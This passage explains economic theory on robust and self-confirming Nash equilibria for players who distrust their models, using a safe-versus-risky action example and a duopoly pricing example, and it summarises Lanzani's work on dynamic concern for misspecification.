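Formenti shows that with such players, a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise between actions, need not be self-confirming, although it would be with ordinary players. Suppose a safe action yields 1 and a risky one yields 2 or 0, depending on which of two actions the opponent takes, and in equilibrium the opponent takes each half the time. Both of the player's actions then have an average payoff of 1, so an ordinary player is willing to mix them. A player with κ = 1 values the risky action at only 0.57, even with a correct model of the opponent, and so always chooses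 the safe one.

Formenti therefore defines a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action that is used is a best choice for a player who has the correct model but doesn't fully trust it. Every robust Nash equilibrium is self-confirming in the new sense, and the two concepts are equivalent if players observe everything about their opponents' play.

The usual relation returns if we also assume that players observe their own payoffs and fear only alternatives consistent with what they observe. A player who has seen the risky action yield 2 half the time then has no reason to value it at less than 1, and robust Nash equilibrium becomes ordinary Nash equilibrium.

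The duopoly's Nash equilibrium is not mixed, but the experiments make each firm's price random, and this has a similar effect. If both firms use the constant model and distrust it, they settle at

p = A/(2B − C + C²σ²/κ).

With σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, this is 0.703 instead of 0.769. Each firm correctly predicts the other's average price but guards against a lower one, so both earn less. If they guarded only against possibilities that their data could not rule out, they would return to 0.769.

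In these examples κ is fixed, but a firm might trust its model more after a run of good predictions. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets an agent's concern fade when a model explains past observations well. The agent's long-run behaviour depends on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied. It may end up trusting its beliefs fully, weighing bad surprises as in the formula above, or judging each action by its worst case alone. Lanzani also shows that behaviour can cycle, and applies this to monetary policy. A cycle can arise if cautious actions produce data that the model explains well, the agent regains confidence and acts more boldly, and the model then explains the new data badly.

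Such concern would not fade for the two firms that settle at a price of 1.25 because they are certain the demand slope is 0.5. The wrong slope keeps adding to their forecast errors. If they responded with κ = 0.01, their price would fall to about 1.02, which is closer to the Nash price only because caution happens to lower prices in this market. With κ below about 0.004, they would charge less than the Nash price and still believe the wrong slope.
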